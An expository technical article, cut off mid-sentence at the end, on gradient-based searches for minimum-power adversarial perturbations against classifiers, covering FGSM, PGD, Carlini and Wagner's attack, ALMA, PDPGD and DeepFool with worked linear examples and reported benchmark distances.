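# Gradient-based search for minimum-power adversarial perturbations, and the non-convex landscapes it has to cross

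## The smallest change that alters a model's output

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a trained model give a wrong output. For example, an image classifier may label a picture of a whale a turtle after a change too faint to notice. Classifiers of radio signals, malware and speech have the same weakness. The perturbation is a vector δ with as many entries as the input x, and the model receives x + δ instead of x. The strength of the weakest perturbation that causes an error is a measure of how robust the model is at that input.

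Finding the weakest perturbation means searching a space with as many dimensions as the input has entries, often hundreds or many thousands. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute how its output responds to a tiny change in each entry, and gradient-based attacks use these derivatives to choose the next step. Researchers use such attacks largely to measure robustness, which requires finding the smallest perturbation that works, whereas a real adversary can use any that works. An attack that finds only a larger one makes the model look safer than it is.

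The problem took roughly its present form in two papers from 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues ran gradient descent on the score of a malicious-PDF detector, limiting how far the altered sample could lie from the original. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They solved this approximately with a general-purpose optimiser and called the results "adversarial examples".

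### Logits, margin and gradient

A classifier with C classes computes C scores from an input, f₁(x) to f_C(x), and picks the class with the largest. These raw scores are the logits; a further step turns them into probabilities without changing their order. If the true class is y, the margin is the true class's logit minus the largest of the others:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x).

The model is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The inputs where the margin is zero form the decision boundary. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) explains why attacks use a quantity like the margin instead of the label. The label is constant except where it jumps between classes, so its derivatives can't guide an attack, whereas the scores of many classifiers are differentiable almost everywhere.

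Each entry of ∇m(x), the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, is the rate at which the margin changes as the corresponding entry of x increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so a short step in the opposite direction lowers the margin faster than any other step of the same length. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the derivatives for training a network, also computes this gradient in one forward and one backward pass.

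### The problem, and its units

The search for the weakest perturbation is then a constrained minimisation:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to argmax over k of f_k(x + δ) ≠ y, with x + δ a valid input.

Here ‖δ‖₂, the ℓ2 norm, is the Euclidean length √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state the problem in this form for several norms and note that it has no closed-form solution for the networks people care about. What counts as valid depends on the data. Pixels must stay between 0 and 1; in the malware problem of Biggio and colleagues, an attacker can add content to a file but cannot feasibly remove any. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label in advance. The formulation above accepts any wrong label, so its minimum is the smallest of the C − 1 minima found by fixing each wrong label in turn. At the boundary, where two classes tie, the tie is usually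 counted as an error, and a practical attack goes slightly further.

Signal engineers speak of energy and power more often than of norms. The energy of δ is the sum of its squared entries, ‖δ‖₂², and its power is that energy divided by the number of entries, n. Squaring non-negative numbers and dividing them by a positive constant both preserve their order, so for inputs of fixed length, the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm also has the least energy and the least power. Power can rank perturbations differently from the other two measures only when the inputs differ in length.

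Power makes most sense relative to the signal it disturbs. The perturbation-to-signal ratio, PSR, is the power of δ divided by the power of x, in decibels: 10 log₁₀(P_δ / P_x). Ten decibels are a factor of ten in power and three are roughly a factor of two. At −20 dB the perturbation carries a hundredth of the signal's power, and its typical entry is a tenth as large as the signal's. Image papers mostly report other quantities, but the conversion is easy. Szegedy and colleagues give distortion as the square root of the mean squared pixel change, which is the square root of power. Many later papers give the ratio ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ for each input, and 20 log₁₀ of that ratio is the PSR. (An average of such ratios over a test set does not convert exactly, since the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.)

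### Two kinds of attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats an attack as a compromise between causing a confident error and keeping the perturbation small, and classifies attacks by which of these aims they hold fixed. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, while fixed-budget attacks search for the perturbation of size at most ε that causes the worst error.

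Fixed-budget attacks usually aim to increase the loss, which training minimises. With two classes, this is equivalent to decreasing the margin m, because the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which rises whenever m falls. Its gradient is −∇m / (1 + e^m), the margin's gradient reversed and rescaled. With C > 2 classes, the equivalence is only approximate, because the loss depends on all the wrong classes and the margin only on the strongest. A loss above log C still guarantees an error and a loss below log 2 guarantees a correct answer, but between those values the loss can rise without the margin falling. Sign conventions also differ between papers. Cinà and colleagues define their loss to be large when the model is right, so in their notation every attack minimises the loss.

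The minimum-norm question is more informative for measuring robustness. Solving it gives a distance for each input, and the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε is the robust accuracy at ε. The same distances therefore give robust accuracy at every ε, while a fixed-budget attack gives it only at the chosen one. That choice can affect how models rank. When Scionis and colleagues moved the budget away from the customary value, 17 defended models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

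### The linear case

One kind of model lets anyone write the answer down. Take two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, positive for the true class, so that f is itself the margin. To reach the boundary the perturbation must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, so no perturbation shorter than |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂ can do it, and equality holds only when δ lies along w. Hence

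δ* = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²,

the perpendicular from x to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, take this formula as the starting point for an attack on curved models.

Let w = (1, 7), b = 0 and x = (6, 2), which gives f(x) = 20. Since ‖w‖₂² = 50, the smallest perturbation is δ* = −(20/50)(1, 7) = (−0.4, −2.8). Its energy is 0.16 + 7.84 = 8. The signal's energy is 40, so the PSR is −7.0 dB.

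Suppose the attacker uses only the signs of the gradient and moves both entries by the same amount. A step of (−ε, −ε) lowers the score by 8ε, so ε has to be 2.5, and the perturbation (−2.5, −2.5) has energy 12.5, which is 1.9 dB above the minimum. But the sign step is the best possible step if the limit applies to the largest change in any single entry (the max norm, or ℓ∞). Its largest change is 2.5, compared with 2.8 for δ*.

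The sign step wastes more power when the weights are more uneven. For a linear model, it needs n‖w‖₂² / ‖w‖₁² times the minimum energy, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This factor is 1 when all weights have equal size and approaches n when one is much larger than the rest. If the weights look normally distributed around zero, the factor is about π/2, or 2.0 dB, so the small example is close to what one would expect in high dimensions. A much larger excess on a real network needs another cause, such as curvature or a badly chosen ε.

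With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary, at distance |f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖w_k − w_y‖₂, and the attacker chooses the nearest. The class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. For example, if one class trails by 20 with a weight difference of length 7.07, its boundary is 2.83 away, while a class that trails by 25 with a weight difference of length 12.5 has a boundary 2 away.

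Balda and colleagues replace the margin with its linear approximation at x and solve both the fixed-budget and minimum-norm problems. For any one norm, the two solutions point in the same direction and differ only in length. The fixed-budget solution has length ε, even if that is too short to cause an error, while the minimum-norm solution is just long enough to cause one. In the linear example, an ℓ2 budget of 2 is too small because the boundary is √8 ≈ 2.83 away. On a curved model, the best direction can change with the budget, so the two solutions can point in different directions.

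### How bad is a random direction?

Finding the gradient requires computation and access to the model, but it lets the attacker use less power than a random search direction would. Suppose the attacker picks a direction at random and moves along it, forwards or backwards, until the label changes. If θ is the angle between that direction and w, the distance to the boundary is 1/|cos θ| times the minimum, and the power is 1/cos² θ times the minimum. In n dimensions, the average of cos² θ over random directions is 1/n, because the squared cosines with n perpendicular axes sum to 1 and each has the same average. A random direction therefore typically needs about n times the minimum power, which is 24 dB more for n = 256.

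The power needed along a random direction varies widely. In high dimensions, cos θ is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so half of all random directions need more than about 2.2n times the minimum power, while the best tenth need less than 0.37n times. Trying more directions helps, but slowly. With n = 256, the best of a thousand random directions still needs around 14 dB more power than δ*.

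*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved the √n rule for the norm, equivalent to a factor of n in power, for linear classifiers and for curved ones whose boundaries bend little enough. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise. The 2016 theorem also covers intermediate cases, in which the attacker searches for the worst perturbation inside a random subspace of s dimensions. The power needed is then about n/s times the minimum, so searching a random hundredth of the dimensions reduces the excess to 20 dB. On four image classifiers, with 1,000 inputs each, the measured norm at that setting averaged 1.04 to 1.10 times the predicted norm.

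That is close agreement, with two reservations. Fawzi and colleagues computed both distances with an approximate attack, so they compared two estimates with each other rather than with the true distance. Their numerical table also goes down only to a hundredth of the dimensions. For a single direction, the theorem requires much lower curvature, and the evidence is only a few plotted boundaries and a sample image.

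Szegedy and colleagues made a small network for handwritten digits misclassify every training image with perturbations whose root-mean-square size averaged 0.058. Gaussian noise of size 0.3, with 14 dB more power, caused errors on only 5% of the images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that noise is so weak because its expected dot product with any fixed vector is zero, so most of its power goes in directions that have little effect on the model's output. They also tested noise as a defence. Training a network on digits with a random +0.25 or −0.25 added to each pixel reduced its error rate on adversarial examples of the same maximum size only from 89.4% to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

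### One step and many steps

Those adversarial examples came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It computes the gradient of the loss L once and takes

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is the sign step of the worked example with ε fixed in advance. On a linear two-class model, it is exactly the most damaging perturbation within the max-norm limit. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a linear model that distinguished threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. On a network, it relies on the loss staying nearly linear over the whole step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that on some data sets, even a very large ε left some inputs correctly classified.

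FGSM is also a poor guide to minimum power. Changing every pixel by an ε of 0.25 gives a root-mean-square change of 0.25, whereas Szegedy and colleagues fooled a comparable linear digit classifier with 0.062, about 12 dB less. The models and test conditions were not identical, and Goodfellow and colleagues were not looking for the smallest ε that would fool the model.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step by many short ones. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each iteration recomputes the gradient at the current point, takes a sign step of size α, and projects the result back to the nearest point within the budget:

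x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) ).

Π is the projection. Under a max-norm budget, it clips each entry to within ε of its original value. Under an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. The natural step under an ℓ2 budget follows the gradient itself rather than its signs. Mądry and colleagues start each run at a random point within the budget so that repeated runs explore different regions. Apart from the random start, the scheme was already present in the algorithm of Biggio and colleagues, which took a step of fixed length along the gradient of its objective and projected the result back whenever it strayed too far from the original sample.

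### Why following the gradient may not be enough

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two points on it. Minimising a convex function over a convex set is comparatively easy, because a point better than all its neighbours is the best point overall. The two-class linear problem is convex. In a non-convex problem, a search can end at a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere.

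One extra flaw makes the worked example non-convex. Suppose the model also gives the wrong answer inside a small disc centred at (7.5, 2) with radius 0.5. The nearest point of the disc to x = (6, 2) is (7, 2), so the perturbation (1, 0) now fools the model with energy 1, which is 9 dB less than the energy of 8 found before. But if the dip in the margin around the disc is narrow, the gradient at x is still (1, 7) and does not reflect the dip. An attack that follows the gradient moves away from the disc and reaches the line at (5.6, −0.8), where sliding along the boundary in either direction only makes the perturbation longer.

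The search is non-convex even for a linear model if there are three or more classes, because the region of wrong answers is then a union of half-spaces. The attacker can still find the best solution by solving one convex problem for each wrong class and keeping the smallest perturbation. With a neural network, the search cannot be reduced to such a short list of convex problems.

Both founding papers discuss this difficulty. Szegedy and colleagues note that their method would be exact for a convex loss but is only approximate for a neural network. Biggio and colleagues worried that the descent could halt in a flat region while the detector still flags the sample, so that the attack fails. They added a term to the objective that pulls the sample towards regions dense with legitimate files. This makes success more likely, but the route is less direct and the resulting change may be larger.

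The distance an attack reports is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum. An attack may reach that minimum, but it cannot by itself show that it has. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) makes too strong a claim when it states that, because of non-convexity, attacks on neural networks "cannot reach the minimum perturbation".

### What "heuristic" means

Writers use "heuristic attack" in different senses that are easy to confuse. It can mean a search by trial and error, or by a plausible guide other than the model's gradient. Biggio and colleagues use "search heuristic" in this way when they suggest guiding the search by the density of legitimate samples if a classifier has no usable derivatives. The word also fits one-step rules such as FGSM, which apply a formula once and do not refine the result.

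Research on verification, which tries to prove that no adversarial perturbation below some size exists, uses "heuristic" far more broadly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applies the term to both FGSM and the attack of Carlini and Wagner, an elaborate iterative optimisation, because neither guarantees that a defence has made a classifier more robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise contrasts "heuristic" evaluations with provable ones. In this sense, every gradient-based attack described above is a heuristic when the target is a neural network. The usage is reasonable for people who want proofs, but it groups careful gradient descent with blind guessing. Comparing the two requires the narrower sense, in which a heuristic attack works by a fixed rule or by trial and error and does not follow gradients over many steps. FGSM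 is a borderline case because it uses a single gradient.

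## Carlini and Wagner's attack and the penalty method

The label doesn't change near x, so the condition that the model must give a wrong answer gives gradient descent no direction to follow. If the attacker drops the condition and minimizes only the perturbation's energy, the result is δ = 0.

The penalty method turns the condition into a price. The attacker chooses a differentiable loss that is high while the model is right and low once it is wrong, and minimises

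‖δ‖₂² + c · loss(x + δ)

over all valid inputs. (This loss runs the opposite way to the one that PGD increases.) The constant c sets how much energy a given reduction in loss is worth. If c is too small, staying near x costs less than crossing the decision boundary, and the attack fails. If c is too large, the perturbation may be stronger than it needs to be. The attacker therefore has to search for c as well as for δ.

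### From L-BFGS to the margin loss

Szegedy and colleagues used a penalty in their 2013 attack. They minimised c‖δ‖ + loss, where the loss is the cross-entropy for the wrong label they wanted. Their optimiser was a version of L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients, that also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Because c multiplies the norm, the largest c at which the attack still succeeds gives the weakest perturbation, although the paper describes a search for the smallest c. Against AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, 64 examples needed an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two of a pixel's 256 brightness levels.

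Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty and changed most of what surrounds it. The change that mattered most was the loss. They compared seven candidates on 1,000 instances and settled on the margin, cut off at zero. For a chosen wrong class t it is

max( max over i ≠ t of f_i(x + δ) − f_t(x + δ), 0 ),

which is positive while another class still beats t and zero once t leads. If any wrong label will do, the counterpart is max(m(x + δ), 0), with m the margin of the true class.

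On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, cross-entropy produced perturbations 25 to 29% larger than the cut-off margin did. With randomly chosen target classes, three other losses computed from the model's probabilities succeeded on only 44 to 55% of instances, whereas the cut-off margin always succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the trouble with probabilities to their uneven slope. Near the original image, the target class has a probability close to zero, and small changes to the image hardly affect it. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ there and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. The search needs a c of around a million to start moving, but once it leaves the flat region, the same c makes the energy term negligible. The target's logit, by contrast, changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, so one value of c suits the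 whole run.

They apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, but it doesn't fit. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the target's probability, and the logarithm removes the flatness, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is largest when that probability is near zero. The larger distances must have another cause, possibly that cross-entropy has no cut-off and keeps falling after the model misclassifies the input.

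### The linear case

The earlier example shows what the cut-off does. The weights are w = (1, 7), the margin at x is 20, and the weakest perturbation is (−0.4, −2.8), with energy 8. Before the cut-off takes effect, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c(20 + w·δ).

Setting the gradient 2δ + cw to zero gives δ = −(c/2)w, and since ‖w‖₂² = 50, the margin there is 20 − 25c.

With c = 0.4 the perturbation is (−0.2, −1.4), which is only halfway to the boundary. The margin is still 10, so the attack fails. With c = 0.8 the perturbation is (−0.4, −2.8) and the margin is exactly zero. Any larger c gives the same answer, because the loss is flat beyond the boundary and the energy term alone pulls the perturbation back. Without the cut-off, c = 1.6 would give (−0.8, −5.6), which overshoots to a margin of −20 and has an energy of 32, four times the minimum.

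In theory, the cut-off lets the attack tolerate a c that is too large. In practice, Carlini and Wagner found that a large c makes the first steps greedy, so they follow the steepest decrease in the loss regardless of the perturbation's energy. That direction is also the best one on a linear model, but on a curved model it may lead to a distant part of the boundary.

### Valid pixels and the optimiser

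Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of keeping pixels between 0 and 1. The simplest clips every pixel after each step, which can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Another puts the clipping inside the loss, but a pixel that has gone far past its limit then has a derivative of zero and can get stuck. The one they adopted replaces the pixels by new variables w_i (unrelated to the weights above):

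x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker can use any optimiser on w without constraints. However, a pixel of value p changes with its variable at a rate of 2p(1 − p), so nearly black or white pixels hardly change at first.

The tanh trick became closely associated with the attack, but the measurements don't show much benefit over plain clipping after each step. With random targets on MNIST, the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with plain clipping, and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. Later penalty attacks went back to clipping after each step.

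Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size of each variable to its recent gradients, all found perturbations of the same quality, but Adam was by far the fastest. In 92% of cases it came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 iterations, though Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 to be safe.

### Searching over c

For each input, the attack repeats the whole descent with different values of c. A binary search raises c after a failure and lowers it after a success to approach the smallest value that works. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 iterations, or 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes for one image and one target.

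Suppose that each round found the exact minimiser of the penalised objective. Then the procedure would be sound. Let E₁ and L₁ be the energy and loss of the minimiser for c₁, and E₂ and L₂ those for a larger c₂. Each minimiser is at least as good as the other at its own c:

E₁ + c₁L₁ ≤ E₂ + c₁L₂ and E₂ + c₂L₂ ≤ E₁ + c₂L₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (c₂ − c₁)(L₂ − L₁) ≤ 0, so the loss never rises as c rises, and a binary search over c makes sense. A minimiser with zero loss is also the weakest perturbation that fools the model. Any other perturbation that fools the model has zero loss too, so one with less energy would have a lower objective value than the minimiser, which is impossible.

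Both arguments assume that gradient descent finds the exact minimiser. They don't otherwise need the margin to be convex, but without convexity the descent can miss that minimiser. Suppose the model in the linear example also errs inside a small disc, which the perturbation (1, 0) reaches with energy 1. For every c above about 0.05, the penalised objective is lowest at the edge of that disc. But a descent that starts at x follows the gradient (1, 7) whatever the value of c, so it misses the disc. It fails at every c below 0.8, and then reports an energy of 8.

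If the loss has no cut-off, even exact minimisation can miss the weakest adversarial perturbation. When the margin drops sharply a little beyond the boundary, raising c can make the minimiser jump from a point the model still classifies correctly to one deep in the wrong region, and no value of c gives the perturbation between them.

If the problem were convex and solved accurately, the smallest successful c would always give the best result. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the distance it gave was within 5% of the best found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. A distance 30% too long means 2.3 dB too much power. "Best" here means the best that their descent found, which may not be the true minimum.

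To avoid local minima, Carlini and Wagner started the search from several random points, drawn uniformly from a ball around the image whose radius was the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the disc example that radius is √8 and the disc covers 1/32 of the ball, so at least one of 50 starts would land in the disc about 80% of the time. The odds shrink fast with dimension. In ten dimensions, a spherical flaw with the disc's radius would fill about one part in 34 million of the ball. Restarts can still work in high dimensions when the search reaches the better minimum from a large region of starting points, but they don't reliably find small isolated flaws.

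### What the attack achieved in 2016

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For each image, they targeted every wrong class, or a sample of 100 classes on ImageNet, and kept the smallest change that produced a wrong label. Every attack succeeded, and the mean ℓ2 distances were 1.36 on MNIST, 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet. The means for DeepFool, the attack built on the linear formula, were 2.11, 0.85 and 0.91. Judged by these mean distances, DeepFool used 3.8, 14 and 9.1 dB more power.

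Random target classes raised the distances to 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. The hardest classes required 2.60 on MNIST and 0.51 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the class with the lowest predicted probability required 2.22.

Some of these changes are smaller than the gap between the brightness levels that an image file can store. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so a distance of 0.17 is a root-mean-square change of 0.003, while one brightness level is 0.004. Rounding to whole levels can therefore undo an attack. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result and, when rounding weakened the attack, repaired the image by changing one pixel value at a time. They counted an attack as successful only if it produced a valid image.

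The large lead over DeepFool did not hold up in later tests on other networks. In *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau (2021) measured mean distances of 1.01 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.13 for DeepFool on an ordinary MNIST network, a difference of 1 dB. On an ordinary network for a reduced version of ImageNet, with Carlini and Wagner's attack cut to 1,000 iterations per round, DeepFool's mean distance was smaller, at 0.54 against 0.75. Even a long optimisation can miss smaller perturbations if it stops too soon or converges to a poor local minimum.

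Carlini and Wagner gave no exact running times, because they had parallelised some of the attacks and not others. They said their own attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones for the ℓ2 and max norms, and took no more than a few minutes per image. That is little time for a real adversary, but a burden for researchers who have to attack thousands of images on many models, or who want to generate fresh adversarial examples throughout training.

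### Breaking defensive distillation

The attack became well known largely because it defeated a defence that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The defence trains two networks of the same shape. The first learns from ordinary labels, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their logits by a constant T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The second network drops this division once it is in use.

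Defensive distillation reportedly cut the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels at a time from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients had shrunk by a factor of up to 10³⁰ and concluded that the model had become smoother. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

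Carlini and Wagner showed that the shrinking was an artefact of scale. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Without the division, a lead of 5 between two classes becomes a lead of about 500, and the losing class has a probability of roughly e⁻⁵⁰⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic, both that probability and its gradient round to zero. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to move in, although the decision boundary may have hardly moved.

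A loss computed from logits avoids the problem. Multiplying the linear example by 100 makes the margin 2,000 and the weights (100, 700). The weakest perturbation is still (−0.4, −2.8), and the search finds it at c = 0.008 instead of 0.8. The loss matters more here than the optimiser, since the old L-BFGS attack also worked on distilled networks when Carlini and Wagner gave it their new loss.

Carlini and Wagner had already broken the defence on MNIST in an earlier note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They shrank the inputs to the final probability step, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and reached the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images. Their later, full attack succeeded on every image. The mean size of its perturbations was almost uncorrelated with the temperature (−0.05), whereas the older attack's success rate had fallen from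 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. That is fair for MNIST, where the smallest adversarial distance rose from 1.36 to 1.7, or 1.9 dB. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.17 to 0.36, or 6.5 dB, which is not negligible, though perturbations of either size are too faint to notice. The claim that distillation makes a network nearly immune was wrong in any case. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that the defence can be seen as an example of gradient masking, where a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial perturbations still exist.

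### Adjusting c during the run: ALMA

A binary search restarts the descent for every new c. The attacker can't simply guess a good value, because the best one varies by orders of magnitude between inputs and between models, as Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack, ALMA, adjusts the penalty weight at every iteration of a single run.

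ALMA first removes the dependence on scale. It divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The result, d, has the same sign as the margin, never exceeds 1, and stays the same if all logits grow a hundredfold. The penalty is then a curve P(d) with two parameters, μ and ρ:

P(d) = μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6 if d ≥ 0, and μd/(1 − ρd) if d < 0.

The slope of this curve at the boundary is μ, which has the same role as c. The curve steepens on the side where the model still classifies the input correctly, and ρ controls how sharply. Where the model is wrong, the curve flattens like a soft version of Carlini and Wagner's cut-off, so a more confident error brings little extra benefit.

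Each iteration begins by computing d at the current point and the slope P′(d) there. It then updates the weight,

μ ← αμ + (1 − α)P′(d),

takes a gradient step on the distance plus the penalty, and clips the pixels. With μ = ρ = 1 and α = 0.9, a point with d = 0.5 has a slope of 2.125, and μ rises to 1.11. At d = −0.5 the slope is 0.44, and μ falls to 0.94. The weight thus grows while the attack is failing and shrinks while it is succeeding. If the linear example used energy and the plain margin, μ would be in balance at 0.8, the value that a binary search over c has to find by repeated runs.

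The textbook augmented Lagrangian method updates μ only after it has nearly finished minimising for the current value, which is too slow for an attack of a few hundred iterations. Updating at every step is faster but makes μ fluctuate, so ALMA smooths it by averaging with α. On one digit that Rony and colleagues show, averaging reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71, or by 1.9 dB. If the attack has found no adversarial example after ten steps and d has fallen by less than 5%, ALMA increases ρ by a fifth. The step size stays constant until the first success and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value, so that the attack refines what it has found. ALMA returns the closest adversarial example it found.

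### PDGD and PDPGD

Matyasko and Chau describe the same task as a game between two players. One chooses the perturbation, to make the norm plus the penalty small; the other sets the penalty's weight, to punish a perturbation that fails. Their primal-dual gradient descent attack, PDGD, uses two positive weights that sum to 1 and minimises

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + e^m),

where m is the margin. After each Adam step on δ, the attack clips the pixels and checks the label. If the model is still right, λ₂ grows by multiplication at the expense of λ₁; if the model is wrong, λ₂ can shrink. The update of δ needs the smooth loss, but the update of the weights uses the actual label, so the attack never has to treat a low loss as proof of success.

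The logistic loss log(1 + e^m) has no cut-off, so a fixed λ₂ that was too large would push the perturbation past the boundary, which the changing weights prevent. In the linear example, the two terms balance at the boundary when λ₂/λ₁ = 2/√50 ≈ 0.28. λ₂ grows when the ratio is below this value, because the model still classifies the input correctly under the best perturbation, and shrinks when the ratio is above it, because the model is then wrong.

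The proximal version, PDPGD, extends the method to measures of perturbation size that have no useful gradient, such as the number of changed pixels. It takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a formula that accounts for the norm exactly. For the ℓ2 norm, the formula shortens the perturbation by a fixed length, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that. When the measure is the number of changed entries, the formula sets the small entries to zero. Minimum-power attacks gain little from the proximal step, since the ℓ2 norm is smooth everywhere except at δ = 0.

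### How much the adaptive weights gained

ALMA used 1,000 iterations in its longer setting. Rony and colleagues compared it with nine-round versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the longest of which averaged 78,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 67,000 on ImageNet. Matyasko and Chau ran their attack for 500 iterations per start, with 100 starts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ten on the reduced ImageNet, then used 500 more iterations to refine the result. The table compares typical ℓ2 distances. Rony and colleagues report the geometric mean of the medians for three networks, while Matyasko and Chau report means for single networks.

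| Test | Carlini–Wagner | Newer attack | Power saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three networks (Rony and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.4 dB |
| ImageNet, three networks (Rony and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.35 | 4.2 dB |
| MNIST, ordinary training (Matyasko and Chau) | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.3 dB |
| MNIST, trained against max-norm attacks (Matyasko and Chau) | 2.08 | 1.06 | 5.9 dB |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training (Matyasko and Chau) | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.5 dB |
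| Reduced ImageNet, ordinary training (Matyasko and Chau) | 0.75 | 0.38 | 5.9 dB |

On small, ordinary networks, the main advantage of Matyasko and Chau's attack was speed. With ten starts, it took 122 seconds for 1,000 MNIST digits, compared with 3,758 seconds for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and its perturbations were only slightly weaker. The comparison somewhat favors Matyasko and Chau's attack, because they chose its learning rate separately for each network but used a fixed rate for the older attack.

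The large reductions in power came on ImageNet and on some networks that had been hardened against attack. On one MNIST network, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, Carlini and Wagner's attack failed on about 97% of digits, even with 90,000 iterations. ALMA fooled the same network on every digit, at a median distance of 1.26. Relying on the older attack would have made that network seem almost unbreakable. Matyasko and Chau's attack also gave lower robust accuracy in their MNIST tests, averaging 33.1% compared with 48.1% under Carlini and Wagner's, over three networks and five sizes of perturbation.

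Adapting the weight does not get rid of local minima. DDN, an attack that adjusts a size limit instead of a penalty, reached a median distance of 0.97 on the hardened network, 2.3 dB below ALMA, although it failed on 0.7% of the digits. Matyasko and Chau's attack also kept improving with more starts. Its mean distance on the MNIST network trained against max-norm attacks fell from 1.11 with ten starts to 1.06 with a hundred. These results date from 2020 and 2021, so the attacks may rank differently today. Without exact minima for the same networks, we can't tell how much further the distances could fall.

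## DeepFool and attacks that approximate the decision boundary

Carlini and Wagner's attack needs thousands of gradients, partly because it has to find a suitable c as well as a perturbation. A linear model requires only one gradient, because a formula gives the distance to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool on the assumption that a network is close to linear over short distances. The attack applies the linear formula, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and applies the formula again.

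### Repeated tangent steps

At the current point x_i, the attacker replaces the margin by its tangent,

m(x_i) + ∇m(x_i)·(z − x_i),

a linear function of z with the same value and slope as the margin at x_i. The point nearest to x_i where the tangent is zero is

x_(i+1) = x_i − m(x_i) ∇m(x_i) / ‖∇m(x_i)‖₂².

DeepFool starts at the original input x, repeats this step until the label changes, and returns the total displacement. With a single input variable, this is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. The steps often approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2%, which raises its power by 0.2 dB.

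The tangent can also overshoot. For a single variable z with margin 4 − z² and an input at z = 1, the boundary is at z = 2, but the tangent reaches zero at z = 2.5. DeepFool stops there because the label has changed. Even without the extra 2%, its perturbation has 2.25 times the necessary energy, or 3.5 dB too much.

With several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary of each wrong class k as

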